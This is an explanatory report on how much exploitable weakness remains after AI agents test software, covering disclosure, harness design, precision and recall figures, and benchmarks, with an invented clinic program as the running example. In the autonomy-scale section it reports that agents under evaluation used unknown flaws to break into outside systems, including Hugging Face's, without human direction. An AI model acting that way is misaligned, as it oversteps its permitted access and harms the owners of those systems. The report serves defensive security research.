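# Software Vulnerabilities That Remain After Automated Security Testing by AI

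## The question and the terms it needs

A software vulnerability is a mistake in a program, or in the way someone set it up, that lets a person do something they should not be able to do. Human experts used to do most of the searching for these flaws, using tools that tried odd inputs or flagged suspicious code. Since 2024 a growing share of the work has gone to AI testing agents, which are language models that use tools to plan and carry out the search themselves. Some of these agents also prove that a flaw is real and write the fix, and an organisation can keep them running all year. People in the field disagree about how much exploitable weakness remains in software that is tested this way.

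Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* gives the optimistic answer. Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, published it in April 2026 after an early version of Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview helped it fix 271 vulnerabilities in one release. Mozilla argues that attackers used to have an advantage because a patient expert could find flaws that no machine could, and an attacker needs only one. If machines can now find whatever an expert can, attackers lose that advantage, and because "the defects are finite" defenders can eventually find them all. A footnote adds that people must still be able to understand the code, which may stop being true as AI writes more of it.

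Gaynor, in *You can't bug fix your way out of the vulnpocalypse*, expects a team that fixes flaws one by one to be overwhelmed. Many flaws share a cause, so he would remove the cause and thereby the whole class. Stenberg (2026), in *Approaching zero bugs?*, notes that every fix and every new feature can introduce a new flaw. He maintains curl, a very widely used data transfer tool, and saw no sign in its records that it was close to zero bugs, though he calls one project very weak evidence. By November, the mood was better in at least one large project. Linus Torvalds, the creator of Linux, wrote that month that fixes were arriving faster than new reports, which "sounds lovely if true", according to ITPro's *OpenAI says its new cyber-focused AI model found thousands of Linux kernel* (2026).

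Part of this dispute is about different quantities. Mozilla is talking about how many of the existing flaws a search can find, Gaynor and Stenberg about the pace of repair and the supply of new ones. A program can hold a finite number of flaws on Monday and a different finite number on Friday. (Nor do commercial ties explain who takes which side: Mozilla works with Anthropic, and Gaynor works for it.)

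### Bugs, vulnerabilities and exploits

Letterbox is an invented program that clinics run so patients can download their letters. When a patient asks for letter 1041, Letterbox checks that they are logged in but not that the letter is theirs, so any logged-in patient can read a stranger's letter by changing the number to 1042. The missing check is a vulnerability. An exploit is a working procedure that uses a vulnerability to gain something. In this example, it is a twenty-line script that logs in with an ordinary account, counts up through the letter numbers and saves every letter.

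The flaw is a zero-day as long as the maker of Letterbox does not know about the missing check or has not yet added it. Zero-days are valuable because no one has protection against them (Schneier, 2014, *Should U.S. Hackers Fix Cybersecurity Holes or Exploit Them?*). Once the maker releases version 2.1 with the check in place, the flaw becomes an N-day at every clinic that still runs version 2.0. N is the number of days since the flaw became public. The script still works at those clinics as well as it did before the release.

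Most bugs are not vulnerabilities. If Letterbox prints the wrong date on 29 February, nobody gains by it. Whether a bug is exploitable depends on who can reach the faulty code and whether they gain anything they did not already have. For example, two routines might both copy text into a space of 64 characters without checking its length. Longer text spills into the neighbouring memory, and carefully chosen text may take control of the program. One routine handles the names of photos that any patient can upload, so its bug is a vulnerability. The other reads a settings file that only the clinic's administrator can edit, and its bug is not a vulnerability because the administrator already controls the machine. Other defences may also limit what an attacker can do with a bug. Firefox runs each website in a sandbox, a separate process with few rights, so an attacker who has found a flaw in the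 code that draws the page usually needs a second flaw to get out.

The numbers shrink in the same way in real projects. About 15 to 16% of the security reports that curl received in spring 2026 described real vulnerabilities, by Stenberg's count, and many of the others described ordinary bugs. Even Stenberg finds it hard to tell the two apart. In *Daniel's week*, he told his mailing list that he had confirmed a vulnerability and then withdrawn it as "just a bug" (Stenberg, 2026).

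OpenAI's October 2026 search of the Linux kernel, the core of that operating system, shows on a larger scale how the count falls from reported bugs to exploitable ones. Agents first picked out the security-relevant code that users with few rights can reach, about 7% of the whole. Other agents reported 2,308 possible bugs there and triggered 1,724 of them. They then used 948 distinct flaws to build exploits that gave an ordinary user full control of the machine, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s upcoming AI model built 948 working Linux root exploits* (2026). The numbers are OpenAI's own, from *A thousand fewer paths to root*. The agents tried to exploit only the most promising bugs, so nobody has shown that the rest are harmless.

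### How testers search, and how they know

The cheapest method is scanning for known flaws by comparing the software on a machine with a catalogue of published vulnerabilities. A scanner would detect Letterbox's outdated image library but miss the unchecked letter number, because no one has published that flaw.

Fuzzing means running a program on many altered inputs and watching for crashes. A photo name of 500 characters will probably crash Letterbox, so a fuzzer has a good chance of finding the upload flaw. But it can request letter 1042 a million times and detect no flaw, because Letterbox returns the letter without an error. Mozilla also found that fuzzing covers a large program unevenly, since some parts are harder to fuzz than others.

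Reading the source code can reveal both flaws. Experts have always worked this way, though slowly, and Mozilla says language models can now do it too. But a reader can still miss a flaw in code that looks right. Imperial College London's *The Jagged Neurosymbolic Frontier* describes such a case in Little CMS, a library that handles colour in images. A guard in the code compares two colour models. Matching models normally have the same number of colour channels, and later memory operations rely on that number. An agent that only reads the code therefore accepts the guard as sound and misses the vulnerability.

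A penetration test is an authorised attempt to break into a running system. For example, a tester logs in to one clinic's Letterbox as a patient and starts changing numbers. The tester may also find that the clinic never changed the administrator's default password, a mistake that does not appear in the source code. But the test covers only the routes that the tester thought of and had time to try.

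Every one of these methods needs an oracle, which is testers' term for a way to recognise that a behaviour is wrong. A crash is a convenient oracle because it indicates a fault in almost any program. For the letter flaw, the oracle is the rule "patients may read only their own letters", which the tester has to know or work out. Flaws like this, where the program runs smoothly but does the wrong thing, are logic bugs. According to Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws*, Anthropic has tried four approaches to finding logic bugs with AI and has reported previously undisclosed flaws in software including macOS and the Rust compiler.

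A suspected flaw becomes a finding when someone produces a proof of vulnerability, an input or procedure that shows the flaw is real. Maintainers, the people who look after a piece of software, often unpaid, increasingly insist on this proof. *The AI driven shift in vulnerability discovery* (2026), guidance from CNCF, a foundation that hosts open-source projects, warns finders that reports without a tested proof will get low priority.

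### What the published numbers measure

Suppose an agent reports 20 flaws in Letterbox and 18 of them are real. Its precision, the share of reported flaws that are real, is 90%. If Letterbox contains 60 flaws, the agent's recall, the share of all real flaws that it reported, is 30%. Reviewers can measure precision by checking the reports. To measure recall, they would also need the total number of flaws, which nobody knows for real software. For this reason, *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field that has not yet been peer reviewed, rated AI systems by precision.

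So most of the high percentages reported in this field are best read as precision. For example, in Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), reviewers, nearly all of them from independent security firms, checked 1,752 flaws in open-source software that Mythos Preview had rated high or critical, and confirmed 90.6% as real. That is a strong result, but the percentage would be the same if the model had missed most of the flaws in that code.

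The reviewers agreed with the model's severity rating much less often, confirming 62.4% of the 1,752 as high or critical. A severity rating estimates how much harm a flaw could do. The usual scale, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, runs from 0 to 10, with "high" starting at 7 and "critical" at 9. It rates each flaw separately, although attackers combine flaws. Open Source Security's *Rules of security* (2026) would nonetheless treat low and medium flaws as ordinary bugs and raise their rating only when someone finds a clever way to chain them together. Handling a report in secret takes maintainers perhaps ten times the effort of a normal bug, a figure the author admits is a guess, so the proposal makes sense for people short of time. It looks riskier if AI makes chains easier to find.

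Once a flaw is public, it usually receives a CVE record, an entry in the public catalogue of disclosed vulnerabilities. Getting one no longer takes much expertise. In *I've never hunted for a software vulnerability before*, Otto (2026), a reporter with no coding experience, describes finding a critical flaw in six hours with two free AI models. The flaw was in a WordPress plugin used by more than 40,000 sites, and it now has a CVE record. Lbath and colleagues counted 89,749 new records from January to October 2026, against 39,638 in the same months of 2025. Because these records cover only disclosed flaws, we can't tell from the increase alone whether the code is running out of flaws or always held far more than anyone thought.

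### From the first mistake to the four stocks

A vulnerability begins when somebody writes it. Provos (2026), in *The day after the zero-days*, recalls adding networking code with a faulty comparison of two numbers to the operating system OpenBSD in November 1998. Such a mistake can go unnoticed for many years. Whoever finds it has to confirm it and report it to the software's maker. The maker triages the report, which means deciding whether it is right and how urgent it is, then writes, tests and releases a fix. Finally, everyone who runs the software has to install the new version.

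Most finders follow coordinated disclosure, in which they tell the maker privately and allow a fixed period, often 90 days, for a fix before they publish. If the fix comes early, Anthropic's policy is to wait about 45 more days so that users can update. Valsorda (2026), himself a maintainer, describes a bargain in which maintainers owe finders a quick response and public credit in return for their insight and silence. He thinks the bargain's premises no longer hold, including the premise that discovery is rare, so nobody else is likely to find the flaw while the maker works on it. Lbath and colleagues cite a 2017 estimate that outsiders rediscover about 5.7% of privately held zero-days in a year. That figure is probably too low when many people search the same code with similar models.

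Residual vulnerabilities are the exploitable flaws still present in running systems after testing. They are the sum of four stocks:

- Undiscovered flaws were in the code during the test, and the test missed them.
- Found but unfixed flaws are waiting for a repair or a release. Stenberg (2026), in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*, announced that many fixes for a single release in October. Of 530 serious flaws that Anthropic had reported to open-source maintainers by May 2026, 75 had a patch, though most of the 90-day periods were still running.
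- Fixed but not installed flaws persist wherever someone has not updated. The time between the moment a fix becomes visible and the moment of installation is the patch gap.
- Newly added flaws entered with code written since the test, including the fixes themselves.

The following example of the sum uses invented numbers. Letterbox runs at 1,000 clinics and contains 100 exploitable flaws. Each flaw at each clinic counts as one unit of exposure, so the total starts at 100,000 units. An AI testing agent finds 90 of the flaws. Three months later, the maker has released a new version that fixes 60 of those 90 but introduces 5 new flaws, and 700 clinics have installed it.

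| Stock | Flaws | Clinics exposed | Units of exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undiscovered | 10 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Found but unfixed | 30 | 1,000 | 30,000 |
| Fixed but not installed | 60 | 300 | 18,000 |
| Newly added | 5 | 700 | 3,500 |
| Total | | | 61,500 |

The agent found 90% of the flaws, and exposure fell by 38.5%. If the maker had a better agent that found 99 of the 100 flaws and nothing else changed, one flaw would remain undiscovered, 39 would be awaiting a fix, and total exposure would still be 61,500. The nine extra flaws found would only move from the undiscovered row to the row for flaws awaiting a fix. With the original agent, the total would fall to 47,750 if 950 clinics updated instead of 700.

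Some flaws are more dangerous than others, which the example ignores. An agent probably finds the same flaws first that an attacker would, so the 90 may have accounted for more than 90% of the danger. But an attacker needs only one way in, and even an updated clinic still has 45.

The stocks also require different work from an attacker. A malicious model (an AI model that pursues harmful ends, either its own or those of a person directing it) has to find an undiscovered flaw itself before it can use it. If a flaw has been fixed but the fix hasn't been installed, the model can compare the old version of the software with the new one to see what changed.

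### From the Cyber Grand Challenge to restricted models

Automated testing is older than language models. In 2016 DARPA, the research agency of the US military, held the final of its Cyber Grand Challenge, in which machines found, exploited and patched flaws in programs written for the contest, without human help. Later that year Google launched OSS-Fuzz, a service that continuously fuzzes open-source projects. Google's Big Sleep agent, built on a language model, reported zero-days in real software in 2024, and in 2025 the finalists of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge found and patched flaws in open-source projects. Lbath and colleagues judge that by October of that year agents had managed discovery, proof and repair on real software without human intervention. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview to selected partners in April 2026. PCQuest's *From Firefox to Linux* (2026) reports that OpenAI released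 GPT-6 Cyber in November, also only to approved customers. Such limits delay wider access to these capabilities, but perhaps not for long. Lbath and colleagues estimate that open-weight models, whose files anyone can download and run, reach the scores of closed models on security benchmarks about eight months later. Continuous testing is also no longer limited to fuzzing. Stenberg, in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, describes an Anthropic service, inspired by OSS-Fuzz, that scans enrolled open-source projects at intervals and emails the maintainers what it finds.

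## How an AI agent finds and proves a flaw

An AI testing agent consists of a language model and a harness, the software that gives the model tools, splits the job into pieces and checks the results. The harness takes the model through a series of steps instead of giving it an entire codebase at once, such as the 40 million lines of the Linux kernel. Each step discards some of the code or findings. *Where AI Vulnerability Discovery Harnesses Go Quiet* (2026), which examines open-source scanners from companies such as Cisco, Visa and Anthropic, finds that a real flaw can be lost at any step, before the model has seen the code or after it has reported the flaw.

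### From the map to the report

The harness starts by mapping the target. It takes the source code, or the address of a running service, and lists the places where outside data enters and the code each one leads to. For Letterbox, the invented clinic program, the list would include the letter page, the photo upload and the login form. If Letterbox also imports files from a hospital every night, but the map lists only web pages, no agent will look at the import. Two maps of the same code can differ widely. Galea Curmi and Wilde (2026), in *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?*, mapped one production program with two code-analysis tools, and the maps shared only 28% of their facts. One covered 69% of the files worth checking and the other 88%.

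Reading everything carefully would cost too much, so the next step is to rank the places on the map. In OpenAI's search of the Linux kernel, "scout" agents did this, and "analyst" agents then read only what the scouts had picked. Galea Curmi and Wilde used a harness that selected about 150 files by simple text patterns. Anthropic offers a tool that works out what an attacker would want from a program and orders the search accordingly. If the ranking is wrong, an agent may never open the file that contains the flaw, even if the flaw would be easy to see.

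An agent then takes a few files from the queue and forms a hypothesis that a particular piece of code fails in a particular way. For the letter page, the hypothesis might be that the code loads a letter by its number without checking that it belongs to the logged-in patient. The model forms the hypothesis by reading the code and following the calls in and out of it. This fails when faulty code looks right, as in the Little CMS example, or when the model stops reading too early. Galea Curmi and Wilde saw smaller models stop too early when the prompt gave them little guidance.

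An agent can produce hypotheses easily, so many of them are wrong. To test one, the agent may search the code for a check it overlooked, or run a copy of the program in an isolated virtual machine and watch it in a debugger. OpenAI's analysts needed 12 hours to produce their 2,308 suspected kernel bugs. Other agents then spent 30 hours trying to trigger them and succeeded with 1,724, according to Help Net Security (ITPro gives 1,726). The remaining 584 probably include false alarms, but they may also include real bugs that need unusual hardware or timing to trigger, and a failed attempt doesn't distinguish the two.

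Some harnesses save money by having the model reread its own claim and either keep or reject it. Galea Curmi and Wilde checked 1,232 reports that their models had rejected this way and found that 680 described real problems. The models had often kept another report of the same problem, but 455 real findings were lost completely, while 3,979 survived. The self-check therefore removed about one real finding in ten.

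A claim that passes its test still needs a proof of vulnerability that other people can run. In the kernel search, the agents had to give an ordinary user full control of the machine with the usual protections switched on. In a sample of 166 exploits, OpenAI's researchers counted 10 techniques that were new to them and to the outside experts they asked. Full control of a machine shows that an exploit worked, but not which flaw it used. In an early run, 20 of 200 successful exploits used a different zero-day from the one OpenAI had assigned, so OpenAI added an independent check that each exploit uses the right flaw. CyberGym, a benchmark built from known vulnerabilities, requires each proof to work on the version with the flaw and fail on the version with the fix. Software with a newly found flaw has no fixed version yet, unless the agent writes one.

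The harness next removes duplicates. Several agents, or one agent on several days, will describe the same mistake in different words, so the harness groups reports by root cause, the mistake that a single fix would remove. In OpenAI's run, this reduced 1,169 exploits to 948 distinct flaws. Grouping too strictly inflates the count and sends maintainers the same report repeatedly, but grouping too loosely is more dangerous because it puts two flaws in one entry, and the maintainer may fix only one.

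Severity rating estimates how much harm a distinct flaw could do. Models tend to rate too high. The reviewers of Anthropic's scan often lowered the model's ratings, and maintainers complained to Galea Curmi and Wilde about inflated ratings. Galea Curmi and Wilde point out that a model can't see every other protection around the code. For example, a clinic might put Letterbox behind the hospital's staff login. The letter flaw would then be much less urgent there, but the source code would not show that the login exists.

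The final step is to write a report containing the proof, the rating and often a proposed fix. People still do much of this work. OpenAI's security researchers review every exploit, patch and rating before anything goes to the kernel's maintainers. In Anthropic's process, staff or an outside firm reproduce the flaw, rate it again and check whether a fix already exists before writing to the maintainer. By May 2026, Anthropic had also sent 1,129 reports without this review, because some maintainers had asked to receive them directly. Another 827 confirmed flaws rated high or critical had not yet been reported.

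### Reading the code or testing from outside

An agent with the source code can examine branches that almost never run. It can also compare similar pieces of code. If the invoice page in Letterbox checks who owns an invoice but the letter page has no ownership check, the agent can spot the difference without running the code.

An agent that sees only the running service has to work from its responses. To find the letter flaw, it needs two test accounts and has to know that one patient should not see the other's letters. It may never find a page that no other page links to. It can crash a copy in a virtual machine repeatedly without harm, but it has to be careful with the clinic's running service because that holds real letters.

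The outside agent does, however, test the system the clinic actually runs, including the default password that nobody changed. If it reads the second account's letter, that shows no other protection stopped it, which finding a flaw in source code can't show. Galea Curmi and Wilde accept that network rules or an earlier login may prevent attackers from exploiting some of the flaws they counted, and that a maintainer may reasonably leave others unfixed. An organisation that owns its code can run both kinds of test, and each covers some of what the other misses.

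### What running continuously adds

A single test covers the program only as it was that day. Several of the scanners in *Where AI Vulnerability Discovery Harnesses Go Quiet* can instead run whenever the code changes. In Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review, for example, a model reviews each proposed change, and tools from Vercel and Rivian can also check only the lines that changed. These smaller reviews are cheap enough to run on every change, and they can catch a flaw before it reaches users.

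But a change can make unchanged code dangerous. The first section described a routine in Letterbox that copies text from a settings file without checking the length, which is harmless because only the administrator can edit that file. If a developer adds a page where patients upload their own settings, the old routine becomes a vulnerability, even if the new page has no flaws. A scanner that checks only the changed lines will miss it, so continuous testing still needs a full search from time to time.

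Full searches are worth repeating even on unchanged code, because language models can give different answers each time. Galea Curmi and Wilde ran each of their set-ups twice on identical code. On average, one run found 68% to 91% of what the two runs found together, depending on the model.

Continuous testing also helps check repairs. The harness can keep every proof of vulnerability and run it again on each new version. If a proof still works, the fix has failed or somebody has undone it. Even if the proof stops working, the fix may block only that one input and leave the mistake in place. Lbath and colleagues therefore count a fix as correct only if it removes the root cause without breaking the software.

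### A scale for autonomy and correctness

Companies call very different systems autonomous. In their November 2026 survey, Lbath and colleagues distinguish how much of the work a person still did from how often the result was right. They describe the amount of human work using levels adapted from those for self-driving cars.

| Level | What the system has been able to do |
|---|---|
| A0 | Nothing in the task |
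| A1 | Advise a person, who performs every action |
| A2 | Carry out specific steps that a person lays out |
| A3 | Plan and run the whole task, though a person prepares each target or helps when it gets stuck |
| A4 | Complete the task on a given target without human help |
| A5 | Choose its own targets and work on many of them over long periods, recovering from its own failures |

Correctness has four categories. At C0, most results are wrong, and the autonomy level does not count. At C1, most are right. At C2, they are right as often as an expert's, or about nine times in ten where nobody has published an expert rate. At C3, they are right as often as an expert's on code that experts and fuzzers had already examined for years.

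The scale rates discovery and validation (deciding whether a suspected flaw is real, and proving it if so) separately, but as of 7 November 2026 their ratings were the same. Both had reached A4 with C2 in systems that anyone can sign up for and in open-weight models. Claude Mythos Preview, which only selected partners could use, had reached A4 with C3 in May. The only systems at A5 were inside AI companies, with C1. The main example was an accident in July, when agents that OpenAI was evaluating used previously unknown flaws to break into outside systems, including those of the AI company Hugging Face, without human direction.

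An A4 rating can still involve a lot of human work, because checking the results afterwards does not lower the level. Anthropic's scan counts as A4 even though outside firms spent weeks on its reports. The correctness categories measure only precision, so a C2 system may still miss many flaws.

AI agents did much of the work behind these ratings. An open-weight model sorted thousands of sources, and agents built on Anthropic's Claude models then read 1,100 of them in full and proposed the scores. A script confirmed that 99.6% of the supporting quotations appeared word for word in the sources. Two of the authors then scored 16 entries and agreed with the agents on the autonomy level of only 10. They wrote down their rules, the agents scored everything again, and in a second check the authors agreed on the highest level for 15 of 16 entries. That second figure is probably too high, because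 by then the authors were reviewing the agents' answers instead of producing their own. Claude models also scored results about Claude, which is a little awkward. Still, the authors checked every entry against its sources, which they publish.

### How often the reports are right

The ratings for discovery rest on a handful of precision figures, and different people did the judging in each case.

The largest published review is of Anthropic's scan, in which Mythos Preview reported 23,019 possible vulnerabilities in more than 1,000 open-source projects and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. Reviewers checked 1,752 of those 6,202 reports and confirmed 90.6% as real and 62.4% as high or critical. Anthropic applies the 62.4% rate to all 6,202 and projects that the scan has found nearly 3,900 real flaws of high or critical severity. This projection holds only if the checked reports resemble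 the unchecked ones, and Anthropic does not explain how it chose which reports to check. If reviewers checked the most convincing reports first, the rates would be lower for the rest. The 90.6% also does not apply to all 23,019 reports, since the review did not include the 16,817 with lower ratings.

Schneier (2026), a security technologist, objects in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* that outsiders cannot check Anthropic's data. "There's something fishy about the data that I don't understand," he writes, and he calls the company's refusal to release details a big problem. He also denies that Mythos finds vulnerabilities better than other models do, but he offers no data to support this.

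Anthropic had already answered this in the announcement he was criticising. Its disclosure policy keeps details private until the waiting periods for fixes and updates are over, because publishing them earlier would show attackers where to look. Anthropic promises much more detail once users have installed the fixes. So far it has named some examples, such as a repaired flaw in the cryptography library wolfSSL that let attackers forge website certificates.

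This is a good reason to keep an unfixed flaw secret, but not to withhold the names of the six reviewing firms or how Anthropic picked the sample, neither of which would help an attacker. As fixes come out, anyone can confirm from the public advisories that particular findings were real. The advisories won't be enough to check the precision figure, because it also depends on the 165 reports that the reviewers rejected, and rejected reports do not get advisories. Lbath and colleagues accept the result as independently confirmed, which seems fair for the claim that the model finds many real flaws in well-studied code. Accepting the exact percentage still requires trusting Anthropic and the firms it works with.

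The reports from XBOW, a company that sells an AI penetration tester, had more independent judges. XBOW used its agent on HackerOne, a platform where organisations invite outsiders to report flaws. By June 2025 it had submitted 1,060 reports. The organisations had closed 886 of them and judged 72% of those to be genuine. Depending on how the open reports are judged, the share for all 1,060 could range from 60% to 77%. However, XBOW's staff reviewed the reports before submission, so the 72% reflects their work as well as the agent's. Without this result, Lbath and colleagues would date the first A4 in discovery to August 2025, when an agent for Android apps had 97% of its reported zero-days confirmed.

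In May 2026, the security firm Doyensec compared two commercial testing agents, XBOW's and Aikido Attack. It confirmed 96% of Aikido Attack's findings, and Lbath and colleagues use this result to rate publicly available systems at expert level for correctness. They do not quote a comparable rate for XBOW's agent or say what either agent missed.

For open-weight models, the C2 rating depends on the study by Galea Curmi and Wilde, in which 94.5% of the reports from one version of DeepSeek V4 Pro held up. This evidence is weaker because the model had already discarded its own doubtful reports, and a second AI model and an automated proof, rather than a maintainer, judged the rest. The researchers are also withholding the program's name while its flaws are unfixed, so Schneier's objection applies here too, although they release their harness and prompts. The same table shows that precision is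 a poor guide to coverage. That DeepSeek version confirmed 50 vulnerabilities per run, while GLM-5.3, another open-weight model, confirmed 121 even though only 85% of its reports held up.

All of these rates come from organised programmes that filter reports in some way before sending them. Maintainers also receive reports from outside these programmes. Lbath and colleagues put the share of reports that were confirmed at about 5% for all reports to curl in 2025 and at 97% for wolfSSL.

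### What a finding costs

OpenAI's kernel search used $1,213,430 of computing at the company's public prices. OpenAI counts 948 flaws with a working exploit and a proposed patch, which works out to about $1,280 each. If every reproduced bug counts as a finding, the total rises to 1,724 and the cost falls to about $704 each. Neither figure includes researchers' pay for reviewing the results.

To show how cheap this is, OpenAI compared it with hacking competitions that have paid $20,000 and $70,000 for a Linux exploit of this kind. Cybernews' *OpenAI’s agent uncovers 1K Linux kernel flaws, saving millions of dollars* puts the value of the 948 flaws at those prices between $18.9 million and $66.3 million. The comparison shows that one exploit now costs far less, but the totals mean little, because organisers paid those prizes when such exploits were rare and nobody would buy 948 of them at that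 price.

Galea Curmi and Wilde report far lower costs, from $0.01 to $2.90 per confirmed vulnerability, depending on the model. Their agents only had to read the code, about 150 files of web software, and the figures exclude the independent review and the proof, which cost the most. A cost per finding is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how much proof the finding needed.

### The model and the harness

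If a good harness can make up for a weak model, restricting the best models protects less than it seems to. Galea Curmi and Wilde tested whether it can, using the same web program, whose flaws were not public, so the models could not have memorised them from published reports. They gave four models three levels of help. The minimal prompt is just a request to find security vulnerabilities. The detailed prompt includes an instruction to think like an attacker, a list of flaw categories and an explanation of common false alarms. The third version adds a map of which functions call each other and where outside data flows. The table gives confirmed vulnerabilities per run, averaged over two runs, with the share of false or unresolved reports in brackets.

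| Model | Minimal prompt | Detailed prompt | Detailed prompt and map |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 80.0 (10.0%) | 86.5 (6.5%) | 80.0 (5.3%) |
| Composer-2.5 | 72.5 (18.4%) | 91.5 (11.2%) | 87.0 (18.3%) |
| GLM-5.1 | 30.5 (13.3%) | 71.5 (28.4%) | 42.0 (29.4%) |
| Gemma-4-31B | 13.0 (32.3%) | 21.0 (20.8%) | 25.5 (32.9%) |

With the minimal prompt, the best model found six times as many vulnerabilities as the weakest, so the model matters a lot. But the detailed prompt more than doubled the number found by GLM-5.1, an open-weight model, bringing it close to what GPT-5.5 found with the minimal prompt. GPT-5.5 found only 8% more with the detailed prompt. A good harness seems to help most when the model would otherwise do poorly.

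The study's main finding is that a detailed prompt with a map improves the weaker models' results by 20 to 86% when findings are weighted by severity. The table suggests that most of the improvement came from the prompt, as the researchers acknowledge. Adding the map to the detailed prompt helped only Gemma, and GLM-5.1 found almost 30 fewer vulnerabilities per run with it. This may be partly because GLM-5.1 read more without the map, since its runs cost about $71 each with the detailed prompt alone, against $24 with the map and $13 with the minimal prompt. The results are also noisy, since a single model's count could shift by a third from one run to the next.

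Extra tools help a model only if it uses them. In another version of the experiment, the models could ask questions about the map at any time. GPT-5.5 did so in every batch of files, and Gemma did so in 3 of the 32.

To see whether the pattern held elsewhere, the researchers gave the same four models 21 files from C and C++ projects, each with a known flaw. With the map, each model found only one or two more flaws. For example, Composer-2.5 went from 17 to 19 and GPT-5.5 from 14 to 15.

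The model may matter more on harder targets. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150 using Mythos Preview, which Anthropic says is more than ten times as many as Mozilla had found in Firefox 148 using the older Claude Opus 4.6. The new model probably does not explain the whole difference, because Mozilla searched different releases and may have improved its harness in between. But no harness in the web experiment came close to a tenfold gain.

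In the wider part of their study, Galea Curmi and Wilde ran 24 combinations of model and harness twice each, all with the detailed prompt. The 48 runs found 265 vulnerabilities in total. The best model, GLM-5.3, found 160 of them (60.4%) in its two runs. Other models found the remaining 105, so a team that adds a second and a third model will usually find more than a team that relies on the best one. Of the 265 vulnerabilities, 38 were each reported by only one model. Elsewhere in the study, Galea Curmi and Wilde confirmed 65 more vulnerabilities and ordinary bugs in the same program that none of the 48 runs had reported.

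## Estimating how many flaws the testing missed

Nobody can count the undiscovered flaws in a real program, so testers have to estimate them. Precision, the share of reported flaws that are real, does not help because it is calculated only from the flaws the agent reported. An agent can even raise its precision by dropping every doubtful report, which removes some real flaws along with the false alarms.

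*Beyond Single Bugs* (2025) shows that precision can stay high while recall falls sharply. The study tested open-weight models on files containing one, three, five or nine vulnerabilities. In C files, Qwen2.5-72B made almost no false reports, but the share of flaws it found fell from 91% in files with one flaw to 39% in files with nine. The smaller Qwen2.5-32B fell from 70% to 15%, with perfect precision throughout. Both models are old by now, so the exact percentages matter less than the drop in recall.

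An empty report is hard to interpret. According to *Where AI Vulnerability Discovery Harnesses Go Quiet*, such a report usually looks the same whether the code is clean, the model missed a flaw or the harness lost it, and published evaluations do not measure how much the harness's own steps reduce recall.

Testers can still estimate recall by planting flaws, using flaws that are already public, comparing two testers' findings, or counting how often the same finding recurs.

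### Planted flaws

In the final of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge in August 2025, teams found 54 of the 70 flaws planted in a set of programs, a recall of 77%, according to The Record's *AI Cyber Challenge winners at DEF CON 2025* (2025) and Infosecurity Magazine's *#DEFCON*. They patched 43 of the 54. In the semifinal a year earlier, teams had found 22 of 59 planted flaws and patched 15, according to slides in Trail of Bits' *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*.

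The 77% is the combined result of seven systems. The winning system, Atlantis, found 43 flaws (61%) on its own and correctly patched 31, by its developers' count in *ATLANTIS* (2025). The 61% is therefore more relevant to an organisation that runs only one system, although it comes from the best of the seven.

Zhang, Park and colleagues later analysed the final using the organisers' database (*SoK: DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*, 2026). Several of them had built competing systems, including the winner. They count 63 planted flaws instead of 70, which may be because they leave out five projects that did not count towards the score. If all 54 flaws found were among those 63, the systems together found 86% of the planted flaws.

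Most of the planted flaws were new ones that the organisers had modelled on old, public flaws. This prevented the language models from relying on memorised answers, but it probably made the flaws easier to find than natural ones. Zhang, Park and colleagues ran an ordinary fuzzer, without any language model, for up to six hours on each entry point, and it found 34 of the 63. Natural flaws that a fuzzer can find in six hours rarely survive in projects that OSS-Fuzz has been fuzzing for years, so those that remain are mostly harder to find.

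The seven systems together found 22 of the other 29 planted flaws, or 76%, so the joint recall hardly drops without the easy flaws, though no single system found more than 16. In 15 of the 22 cases, the organisers had told the systems which code had just changed, usually a few hundred lines. Those challenges are a fair test of an agent that reviews every change, but they are easier than searching a whole program.

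Every planted flaw also had to make the program misbehave in a way the contest's checks could detect. Logic bugs like the missing check in Letterbox rarely do this.

Some features of the contest lowered the results. Testing the network tool Wireshark took about a terabyte of disk space, which probably crashed two of the leading systems. Other systems lost points because of bugs in their own submission code. A company running an agent on its own program can restart the agent after a crash, so the contest may understate what the same systems would find in ordinary use.

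The systems also found 25 real, previously unknown flaws in the contest's code (the announcement in August had counted 18). Nobody can calculate recall for these because the total number of real flaws in the code is unknown. The teams patched 12 of the 25, a much smaller share than the 43 of 54 planted flaws they patched, which is another hint that the planted flaws were easier, at least to repair.

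### Known flaws

A cheaper method is to run an agent on an old version of a program, from before its now public flaws were fixed, and count how many of them it finds.

The best-known collection for this is *CyberGym* (2025), with 1,507 real vulnerabilities from 188 projects. In its main task, the agent receives a description of the flaw along with the code and has to write an input that triggers it, so the score doesn't measure recall. The best agents scored about 20% when CyberGym came out, but that figure is now mostly out of date. *Revelio* (2026) used 100 of CyberGym's codebases to test how well an agent could search for flaws, and its agent found 69% of the known memory-safety flaws. *Revelio* argues that agents are close to solving this kind of detection, if CyberGym is representative, although its own agent missed almost a third of the known flaws.

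Other collections test more than discovery. Zhang, Ji and colleagues (2025) built *BountyBench* to measure, in dollars, how AI attackers and defenders affect real systems, and *CyberGym-E2E* (2026) tests discovery and repair together. An agent that finds flaws but writes bad patches can get a low combined score, so only the discovery score is useful for estimating recall.

*Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (2026) tested nine agents using more recent models on 265 flaws. Grok 4.6 found 78% of them, GPT-6 sol 76%, GLM 5.3 75% and Claude Opus 5.5 74%, while MiniMax M3 found only 32%. Eight of the agents had 779 misses in total. The agent had failed to open the file containing the flaw in only 1.5% of these misses, and in 67.5% it reported something else in the same file. Some of those reports may have been correct, which would fit the pattern in *Beyond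 Single Bugs*, where models found a few flaws in a file and missed the rest.

A model may have seen the fixes and descriptions of published flaws in training. It may then report a flaw because it remembers the advisory, and it will do worse on code that nobody has written about. Switching off web search does not remove what the model has memorised, so a better check is to use flaws that became public after its training data ends. Revelio was also tested on very recent vulnerabilities with web search off, and got results similar to those on CyberGym. This makes it less likely that memory explains most of the 69%.

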